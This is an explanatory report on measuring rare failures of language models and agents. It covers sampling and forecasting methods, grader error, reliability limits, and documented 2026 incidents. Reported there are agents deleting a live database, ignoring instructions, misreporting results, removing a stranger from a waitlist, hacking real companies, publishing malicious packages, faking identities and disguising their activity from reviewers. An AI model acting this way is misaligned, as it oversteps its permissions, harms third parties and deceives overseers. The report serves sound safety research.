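Even 150 runs will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with greedy decoding, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Few testers can repeat every prompt that often.

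Angell and colleagues used a standard method for rare events called importance sampling. They altered the model so that it produced bad answers much more often, sampled from this altered version, and then corrected for the alteration by giving each answer a weight:

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples and xᵢ is the i-th answer. h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would give exactly that answer, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered one would. Software can calculate both by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

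Suppose a prompt has only one bad answer. The original model gives it once in 10,000 runs, and the altered model gives it half the time. Each bad answer from the altered model has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model will be bad, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, the correct probability. With 500 samples from the original model, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no failure at all.

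The altered model has to resemble the original closely enough that its bad answers are ones the original might also give. If it fails in quite different ways, most of its bad answers get weights near zero, and the estimate depends on a few answers with very large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore compared many altered versions on some of the prompts and chose the one expected to give the least noisy estimates.

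The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for two kinds of error that ordinary users meet: false statements, and sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user instead of giving an accurate answer. The reduction in samples was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

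Testers need the model's internal numbers to alter it in this way, so a business that rents a hosted model needs the provider's help to use the method. The tests covered single answers from models that do not reason first, not long runs by agents. If the original model has a kind of failure that the altered version almost never produces, a few hundred samples will probably contain no examples of it, and the estimate will be too low with no sign that anything is wrong.

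Each estimate applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests. The paraphrases weren't meant to trick the models, but the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase, so a tester who measured only the original would have concluded that the request was safe.

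### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Customers will send wordings that nobody has tested, so an operator also needs to know how likely the worst of them might be to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from near misses, which are test prompts that passed but could have failed. A prompt that passes once may still have a 2% chance of failing on each run, and a tester learns more from that chance than from the single pass.

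The method begins by measuring the failure probability of every prompt in the test. As the number of prompts grows, the worst one found so far tends to get worse. Jones and colleagues noticed that it often does so in a regular way:

−ln(failure probability of the worst prompt in n) ≈ C / n^β

C and β are constants that depend on the model and the kind of failure. This relationship is a straight line when plotted on a suitable scale, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. In the following example, which uses invented figures, each tenfold increase in prompts halves the value on the left of the formula.

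| Number of prompts | −ln(probability) | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 13.5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

A team that tested 1,000 of these prompts once each might well see no failures, but based on the forecast it would expect the first 100,000 to include a prompt that fails more than a third of the time.

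Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit those instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe system.

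The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is much larger than the 72% might suggest. Some forecasts must therefore have been wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, though mostly for probabilities so small that the difference in percentage points was tiny. These experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which software can calculate with little computation, rather than the probability of any answer with the same content. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

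In another experiment, researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about situations such as being shut down. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing an unwanted action were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no instructions in the test had produced an unwanted choice, which is when a forecast is really needed, the errors were 14 and 18 points.

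The larger sets in these experiments had at most a thousand times as many prompts as the tests, but a popular service may handle millions of times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at that scale, but they could not check. They also drew the test prompts and the larger sets from the same source.

### When the worst prompts are of a different kind

The extrapolated line can also be wrong when the test prompts come from the same source as users' prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to go wrong on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. If the test lacks the kind of prompt that is dangerous, its highest scores come from other kinds, and a line extended from those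 scores gives no information about the missing ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum break the error in the forecast into several parts. One is noise, which tends to make the forecast too high and may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low. Another comes from assuming a straight line when the true relationship is a curve, which can push the forecast either way. A, third comes from a kind of prompt missing from the test sample, which always pushes the forecast down. Schwarzer and Niekum tried eleven models on prompts from real users that a filter had marked as toxic, and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven.

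A better forecasting formula cannot solve this if common prompts carry no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of tasks into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the deployment's worst scores from the test, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. A model could also reduce the error by becoming predictably worse. In one trial without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main method therefore uses only the adjustments that would lower a task's risk.

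In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training cut it by a factor of less than six. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. This training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and training the agent to do better at the task cut it by a factor of 15. After a further correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for this training and 26 for training on the task.

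For the toxic prompts from real users, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. The new tasks in the tests were of the same kinds as those in training, so the method can reduce surprises from kinds of request a developer has thought to include, but it has not been shown to help with kinds nobody has thought of.

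### Errors made by the grader

All of these methods need someone or something to decide whether each run failed. With thousands of runs, this grader is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes too. Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of runs, and the grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1% of good runs. In 100,000 runs there would be:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 100 |
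| Good runs | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,099 |

About 91% of the flags would be false, and the measured failure rate would be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. If the developer then fixed every fault, the measured rate would fall only to 1.0%. More runs would not help, because the grader would still flag 1% of good runs.

A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

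true failure rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Here f is the share of good runs that the grader wrongly flags, and s is the share of real failures that it catches. With the figures above, the formula gives the correct failure rate of 0.1%. But if the tester believes f is 1% and it is really 0.9%, the true failure rate is 0.2%, and if f is really 1.1%, the true rate is zero. People would have to check about 38,000 good runs to measure f to within a tenth of a percentage point.

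Having people review the flags usually takes less work. Reading 1,099 flagged runs would remove the false alarms, but it would not reveal failures that the grader missed. Missed failures weaken the evidence from a clean test, because the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s), where n is the number of runs and s is the share of failures the grader catches. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated grader with one author's judgement of 200 answers. The grader caught 76% of the failures that the author found, and 81.1% of its flags were right. At that catch rate, 300 clean runs would rule out only failure rates above 1.3%.

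False flags could also account for some of the hidden failures. A prompt counted as failing if the grader flagged any one of its 150 answers. If the grader wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand, at random, 14% of safe prompts would get at least one flag, which is close to the 16.0% reported for Qwen. A check of 200 answers is too small to rule out such a low error rate. The same grader flagged only 3.8% of the equivalent Gemma prompts, so its false-flag rate was probably below one in a thousand, at least on Gemma's answers.

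For some tasks, ordinary software can do a stricter check, such as comparing the amount an agent refunded with the amount due. This check will rarely be wrong unless the recorded answer is. But grading becomes the main obstacle as test runs become easier to do. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the testing equipment and the grader had therefore become more important.

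### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers met these limits long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculated how long NASA would have to test a flight-control program to show that its chance of failing on a ten-hour flight was below one in a billion. A program at that limit would fail about once every ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

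Those figures assume that testing is no faster than real use. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a system that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second could pass an equivalent test in 16 days. Prompted systems fall between these two cases. A provider can run thousands of copies at once, so time is less of an obstacle than money. At one cent per run, three million runs would cost $30,000, but the three billion needed to show a failure rate below one in a billion would cost $30 million. The grader would also have to be almost perfect, and the test requests would have to represent real ones accurately, including very rare cases.

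Combining several less reliable systems may not remove the need for such a test, because the systems can share weaknesses. If three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their errors are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours, so a vote among the three would be extremely reliable. But if a shared weakness makes two of them fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer would wrongly conclude that the errors were independent.

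In an experiment cited by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens partly because some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to a vote among language models.

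Littlewood and Strigini considered what evidence could supplement testing. If a developer's ten earlier products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will do so is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, far below the confidence that a one-in-a-billion claim needs. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches a formal description of what it should do, but the description may not match the real world, and most requests in ordinary language have no formal description. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not very much. To claim a typical life of a million hours without failure after a thousand hours of testing, someone must have believed the claim almost as strongly before the test.

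Safety engineers broadly accept this point. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recognises the difficulty of demonstrating very high reliability by statistical testing. Engineers disagree about what to do instead. According to Littlewood and Strigini, some respected practitioners think that attaching probabilities to design faults is useless, and even dangerous, because people can easily deceive themselves with the numbers. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that a calculation is useful even when it shows little ground for confidence.

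They also deny that their paper set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how confident one needs to be. Testing can support a much stronger claim about a prompted system that does one narrow job, where every result can be checked easily and exactly, than about a general assistant whose answers need a judge.

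### New users and new versions

An estimated failure rate applies only to the mix of requests it is based on. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability can differ considerably from one user to another. Suppose an airline's assistant fails on 1% of questions about group bookings and on one in 100,000 of all others. If group bookings make up 1% of questions, the overall failure rate is about one in 9,000. If an advertising campaign raises their share to 20%, the same assistant fails on about one question in 500.

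The airline can recalculate the overall rate because it knows the rate for each kind of question. Operators seldom have such a breakdown for rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of tasks can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases, once the number of tasks is large enough. An operator who checks that this month's requests resemble last month's on average has learned little about the rarest failures. Jones and colleagues suggest continually updating the forecast from real requests, which would at least add new kinds of request to the sample as they appear.

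A new version of the model, even one that only repairs a fault, makes the failure rate harder to estimate because the earlier runs came from a different system. Littlewood and Strigini note that fixing one fault can introduce another, possibly a worse one, and that running the program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. An airline that tests 10,000 requests a day needs 300 days to reach three million. If the provider replaces the model or the airline edits the prompt on day 200, the two million clean runs so far will have tested only the earlier version of the assistant.

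## What errors occur in real use, and can their rate be known?

A test of the airline's assistant does no harm because the refunds aren't real. In real use, an agent can delete a company's records or take a stranger's place in a queue before anyone checks its work. Companies, journalists and a government institute have documented several cases from 2026 well enough to show how such errors happen. Their rate is harder to work out because that also requires a count of the jobs that went well.

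### A coding agent deletes a company's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the episode in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

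The agent had a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes. According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it found mismatched login details. It searched the company's code instead of stopping to ask, and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the job. It used the token to tell Railway, the company that hosted the data, to delete a storage volume. That command removed the live database and the volume's backups in nine seconds, according to an article copied in the AI Incident Database.

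Nobody had approved the deletion, and no safeguard stopped it. The token gave access to much more than the job required. Railway had a feature that delayed deletions, but Tom's Hardware reports that commands sent by software bypassed it and took effect immediately, with no way to undo them. Railway recovered the data anyway and has since fixed the bypass. The disruption lasted about 30 hours.

An earlier case also involved false reports. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who had told it to make no further changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin also complained that it had invented data and misreported test results. False reports can make an error worse, because a user who trusts them won't look for the fault or try to repair it.

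### A booking agent removes another customer

Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian AI company, asked OpenClaw, an agent program running on Claude, to get him a place in a popular morning class at his gym. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list, although Bird had not asked it to.

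That person had been ahead of Bird in the queue for an earlier class, according to *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi* (Demir, 2026). Removing them brought Bird closer to what he had requested, but in a way he would not have approved. A person booking on his behalf would probably have understood, without being told, that a request for a gym class doesn't include pushing somebody else out of it.

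The gym's software also lacked a basic safeguard to stop one customer from cancelling another's booking. News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) traces the removal to this flaw in the software's authorization checks. The harm was small, but it fell on a stranger, and the agent said it could not put the person back on the list.

### Security tests that reached real companies

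AI developers test models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In four such exercises, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them in July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth in September. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

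In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company online and attacked it in four runs, downloading user data and deleting records. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company would install a certain program from PyPI, a public library of Python software. No program of that name existed there, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name. Opening an account required an email address, so it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. PyPI removed the program less than an hour after publication, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company and leaked login details, which the model used to enter that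 company's live database. Removing the program could not recover any data already copied.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. When researchers showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, it classed 79% as signs of a real system. During the run, it had clearly identified the system as real in only about 1% of its actions, so the mistaken assumption did not come from an inability to interpret the evidence. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task.

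This is also a reason to be cautious about agents' explanations in the other cases. Crane's agent produced a written "confession", and Bird's produced a statement that it had been testing its capabilities. A model generates such explanations after the action, and they may not describe what caused it.

Clearer instructions would have helped, though the effect might have faded quickly. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its turns came in between. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped once its reasoning identified a victim as a real company. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so it may have stopped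 in the original run by luck.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior in its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

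AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test, and noticed the agents' behavior only because its general security system detected unusual data transfers. Mistakes in some prompts made the task look impossible within the rules. These mistakes do not fully explain the behavior, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

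The public does not know how many jobs AI agents do or how many times they fail. Suppose agents do a billion jobs a year and newspapers report 100 serious errors. The reported rate would be one error in ten million jobs. If only one serious error in a thousand became public, the true rate would be one in 10,000.

Dramatic errors are more likely to become public than quiet ones. A company whose database vanishes will notice within minutes, but a traveller whose expense claim is underpaid may never notice. Even serious intrusions can go undetected. Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations in its July account, and neither had detected the attack. The gym case is public partly because Bird wrote about it in a blog, quoted in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026).

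Incident databases have this bias too because they collect what others have published. The AI Incident Database entry on PocketOS is based on three reports. Such entries are useful for learning what can go wrong, but their number depends on how many people use agents and how interested journalists are, as well as how often agents fail. Counts from companies that sell protection against rogue agents deserve extra caution because those companies benefit from high counts.

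Larger collections have the same problem. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The study found 698 incidents of "scheming" in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on the social network X. Dividing one number by the other gives about 0.4%, but people don't post a random sample of their conversations. The number of incidents also rose 4.9-fold in six months, but the rate would not have changed if the use of agents had grown just as fast.

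Surveys of whether firms have seen an agent fail mostly measure how much those firms use agents. If two firms' agents each get one job in 10,000 wrong, a firm that runs 200 jobs a year has a 2% chance of at least one failure, while a firm that runs 50,000 has a 99% chance.

Even an organisation with complete records has to decide which uses to count when calculating an error rate. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found six in which it had attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. That review missed some transcripts, so the company later scanned about 481 million from many kinds of testing and training. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found seven such runs in all, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of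 the added transcripts came from settings where such an attack was unlikely or impossible.

Rates for a single model vary just as much. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise, it took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, but the exercise could be solved only by breaking the rules, and another AI system was trying to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use, so neither figure can be applied to a customer's office assistant. AISI's runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

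### Rates from real conversations

Developers can estimate error rates better than outsiders because they hold records of both good and bad conversations. The most detailed published figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT misbehaved in real conversations and checked whether they could have predicted the rate.

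They took conversations between users and an older model, GPT-5.2, removed the last reply, and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. Another model graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After GPT-5.4's release, the same grader examined its replies to real users, drawn from a sample of about 700,000 conversations in March 2026. The table shows some of the results per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
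|---|---|---|---|
| Stating something that its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search | 11 | 2 | 35 |

By this count, about one in 390 GPT-5.4 replies falsely claimed that the work was done. The forecast predicted the threefold rise in false statements about tools, but its estimate for the calculator trick was 21 times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast over several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

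Many rates barely changed between models, so a prediction of no change was hard to improve on. The simulation came closer than that prediction for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, and had no significant advantage overall. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer for eight of them.

The simulation was also better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. For prohibited content, such as harassment, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases with large changes, compared with seven for the usual tests. One likely reason is that the simulation uses an ordinary mix of requests. The usual tests are also easy to recognise. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled almost all of the usual tests as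 tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones.

Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated setup differed from the live service. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live setup, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They improved the simulation after the model's release but before looking at the results, so these forecasts were not made entirely in advance.

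The forecast and the outcome could agree closely and both be wrong, because the same grader produced both numbers. If the grader wrongly flagged one honest reply in a thousand, about 100 of the 259 replies it flagged for falsely claiming that work was finished would be false alarms. The researchers checked their graders but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

The figures also leave out honest mistakes, such as a misread hotel bill. The first row of the table, for example, counts a false statement only if the model's reasoning shows that it is false. The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through the interface companies use to build their own products. An airline that runs its assistant on an OpenAI model therefore can't take the assistant's error rate from this table.

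Rare failures are also hard to measure. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. People outside the company can make rougher estimates of how often a behavior occurs by using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

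### Counting errors by agents at work

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change files and websites. An unreleased model that repeated old jobs on live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 recorded runs by its employees' coding agents. When the imitating model had access to the original files and records of past tool use, a model asked to pick out the real run did no better than chance. Rates of misbehavior in simulated GPT-5.4 runs were also close to those in the real ones. These results are promising for programming, but they don't establish how often agents that handle refunds or bookings misbehave.

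OpenAI also monitors its employees' coding agents directly. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company checked tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which suggests that it misses few errors of the kind people notice. This is weaker evidence about errors that people tend to overlook.

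An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 attack and found that it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept describing the targets as simulated in its written reasoning. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

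## How do users' own mistakes add to the errors, and does human review remove them?

Counts of a model's errors leave out accidental misuse, such as when someone books a hotel room based on a spending cap given by a general chatbot that had no access to the real figure. Organisations depend on people to catch the model's errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Melissa Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

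### Why ordinary language invites accidental misuse

An online expense form accepts only a date, a vendor and an amount, so a user can't ask it whether a headache needs a doctor. A chat window accepts both requests and answers both fluently. It looks the same whether the model always gets a task right or usually gets it wrong. Requests in ordinary language don't produce syntax errors, so nothing warns the user when a request goes beyond what the system can support.

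The wording of a reply may not reveal an error either. A colleague who is guessing often hesitates, but a model's output can present an invented cap on hotel costs as smoothly as a real one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that assured language leads people to accept more wrong advice, but found no study that had tested this directly. Experience helps people spot errors only if they get enough of it. Staff who handle invoices every day can learn that their assistant fails on foreign ones, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain once in ten years can't learn where it tends to go wrong.

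Researchers studied these problems in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation. The last column applies their terms to an expense agent.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Choosing to switch automation on or off | An employee lets the agent fill in routine claims and types unusual ones by hand |
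| Misuse | Relying on automation too much | An employee submits the agent's claims without reading the amounts |
| Disuse | Neglecting automation or using it too little | Staff ignore the agent's warnings because most earlier ones were false |
| Abuse | Automating a job without regard for the effect on the people who work with it | A manager leaves one clerk to approve 900 claims a day |

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe misuse in this sense as failures that people cause "inadvertently". One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

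Poor design can cause people to rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse, or relying on it too little, mainly to false alarms, which often arise because designers overlook how rare the problem is. When errors are rare, false warnings from an expense agent or an automated grader can far outnumber real ones. The clerk with 900 claims has about half a minute for each, so the clerk can hardly avoid relying on the agent too much. Calling this job design "abuse" puts the responsibility on whoever designed the job.

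### Misuse that a provider should foresee

Product-safety law expects manufacturers to allow for what people predictably do with a product, such as standing on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb, as well as for the uses stated on the label. The European Union took the same approach to AI in its AI Act, which the legal scholar Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls "a product safety legislation at heart".

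Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales material. A company that advertises a chatbot for health questions would therefore struggle to argue that such questions fall outside its purpose, even if the manual contains a disclaimer.

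The definition depends on how people can be expected to behave, so a user's carelessness does not by itself excuse the provider. Teichmann explains in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* that providers must anticipate such misuse and take measures that reflect the state of the art. The Act's strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

The EU AI Act defines misuse more narrowly than Parasuraman and Riley do. A patient who uses a medical chatbot as advertised and believes a wrong answer has relied on it too much, but has still used it for its intended purpose. If the system is high-risk, its provider must still address that risk, because the Act also covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health and safety. Experiments with ordinary users can show which mistakes are foreseeable.

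### Members of the public with medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran such an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms in each. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

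The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses between August and October 2024.

When the models were given the full scenario without a human user, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

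The researchers also searched the conversations to see where the right answer got lost.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model during a conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened because the models lacked necessary facts. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, users left important information out of their first message, and they added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Doctors ask questions because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

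Participants also had little success separating the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. The models' responses contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of conditions correct.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

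Tests without real users would not have predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on a scenario did not predict how real people would do on it.

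The participants were playing a role, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or might panic. The chatbots are also old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using those models would do better.

Several tests of newer systems have left out the users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such a test accounts for some of the failures. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged the urgency correctly in only 43% of cases. It recognised all 28 emergencies, so all its errors were in less urgent cases.

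Larger trials with real users test some of the likely remedies. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 13,917 people to five versions of a symptom checker, some of them instructed to ask follow-up questions. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, compared DeepSeek with a search engine among 6,360 people. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is testing a more structured chat window, designed to draw out symptoms that users haven't mentioned and make the advice easier to interpret.

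### What review does to an error rate

The usual remedy for errors, whether they begin with the model or the user, is to have a person check the result. If e is the error rate before review and c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, then:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c)

With an error rate of 5%, 1,000 expense claims contain 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of them corrects 40 and leaves 10, which is an error rate of 1%.

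Reviewers may pay less attention when they seldom find errors, and so may catch a smaller share of them. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that reviewers catch a fixed share, such as 80%, at any error rate. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Error rate before review | Share caught | Error rate after review | Results read per error caught |
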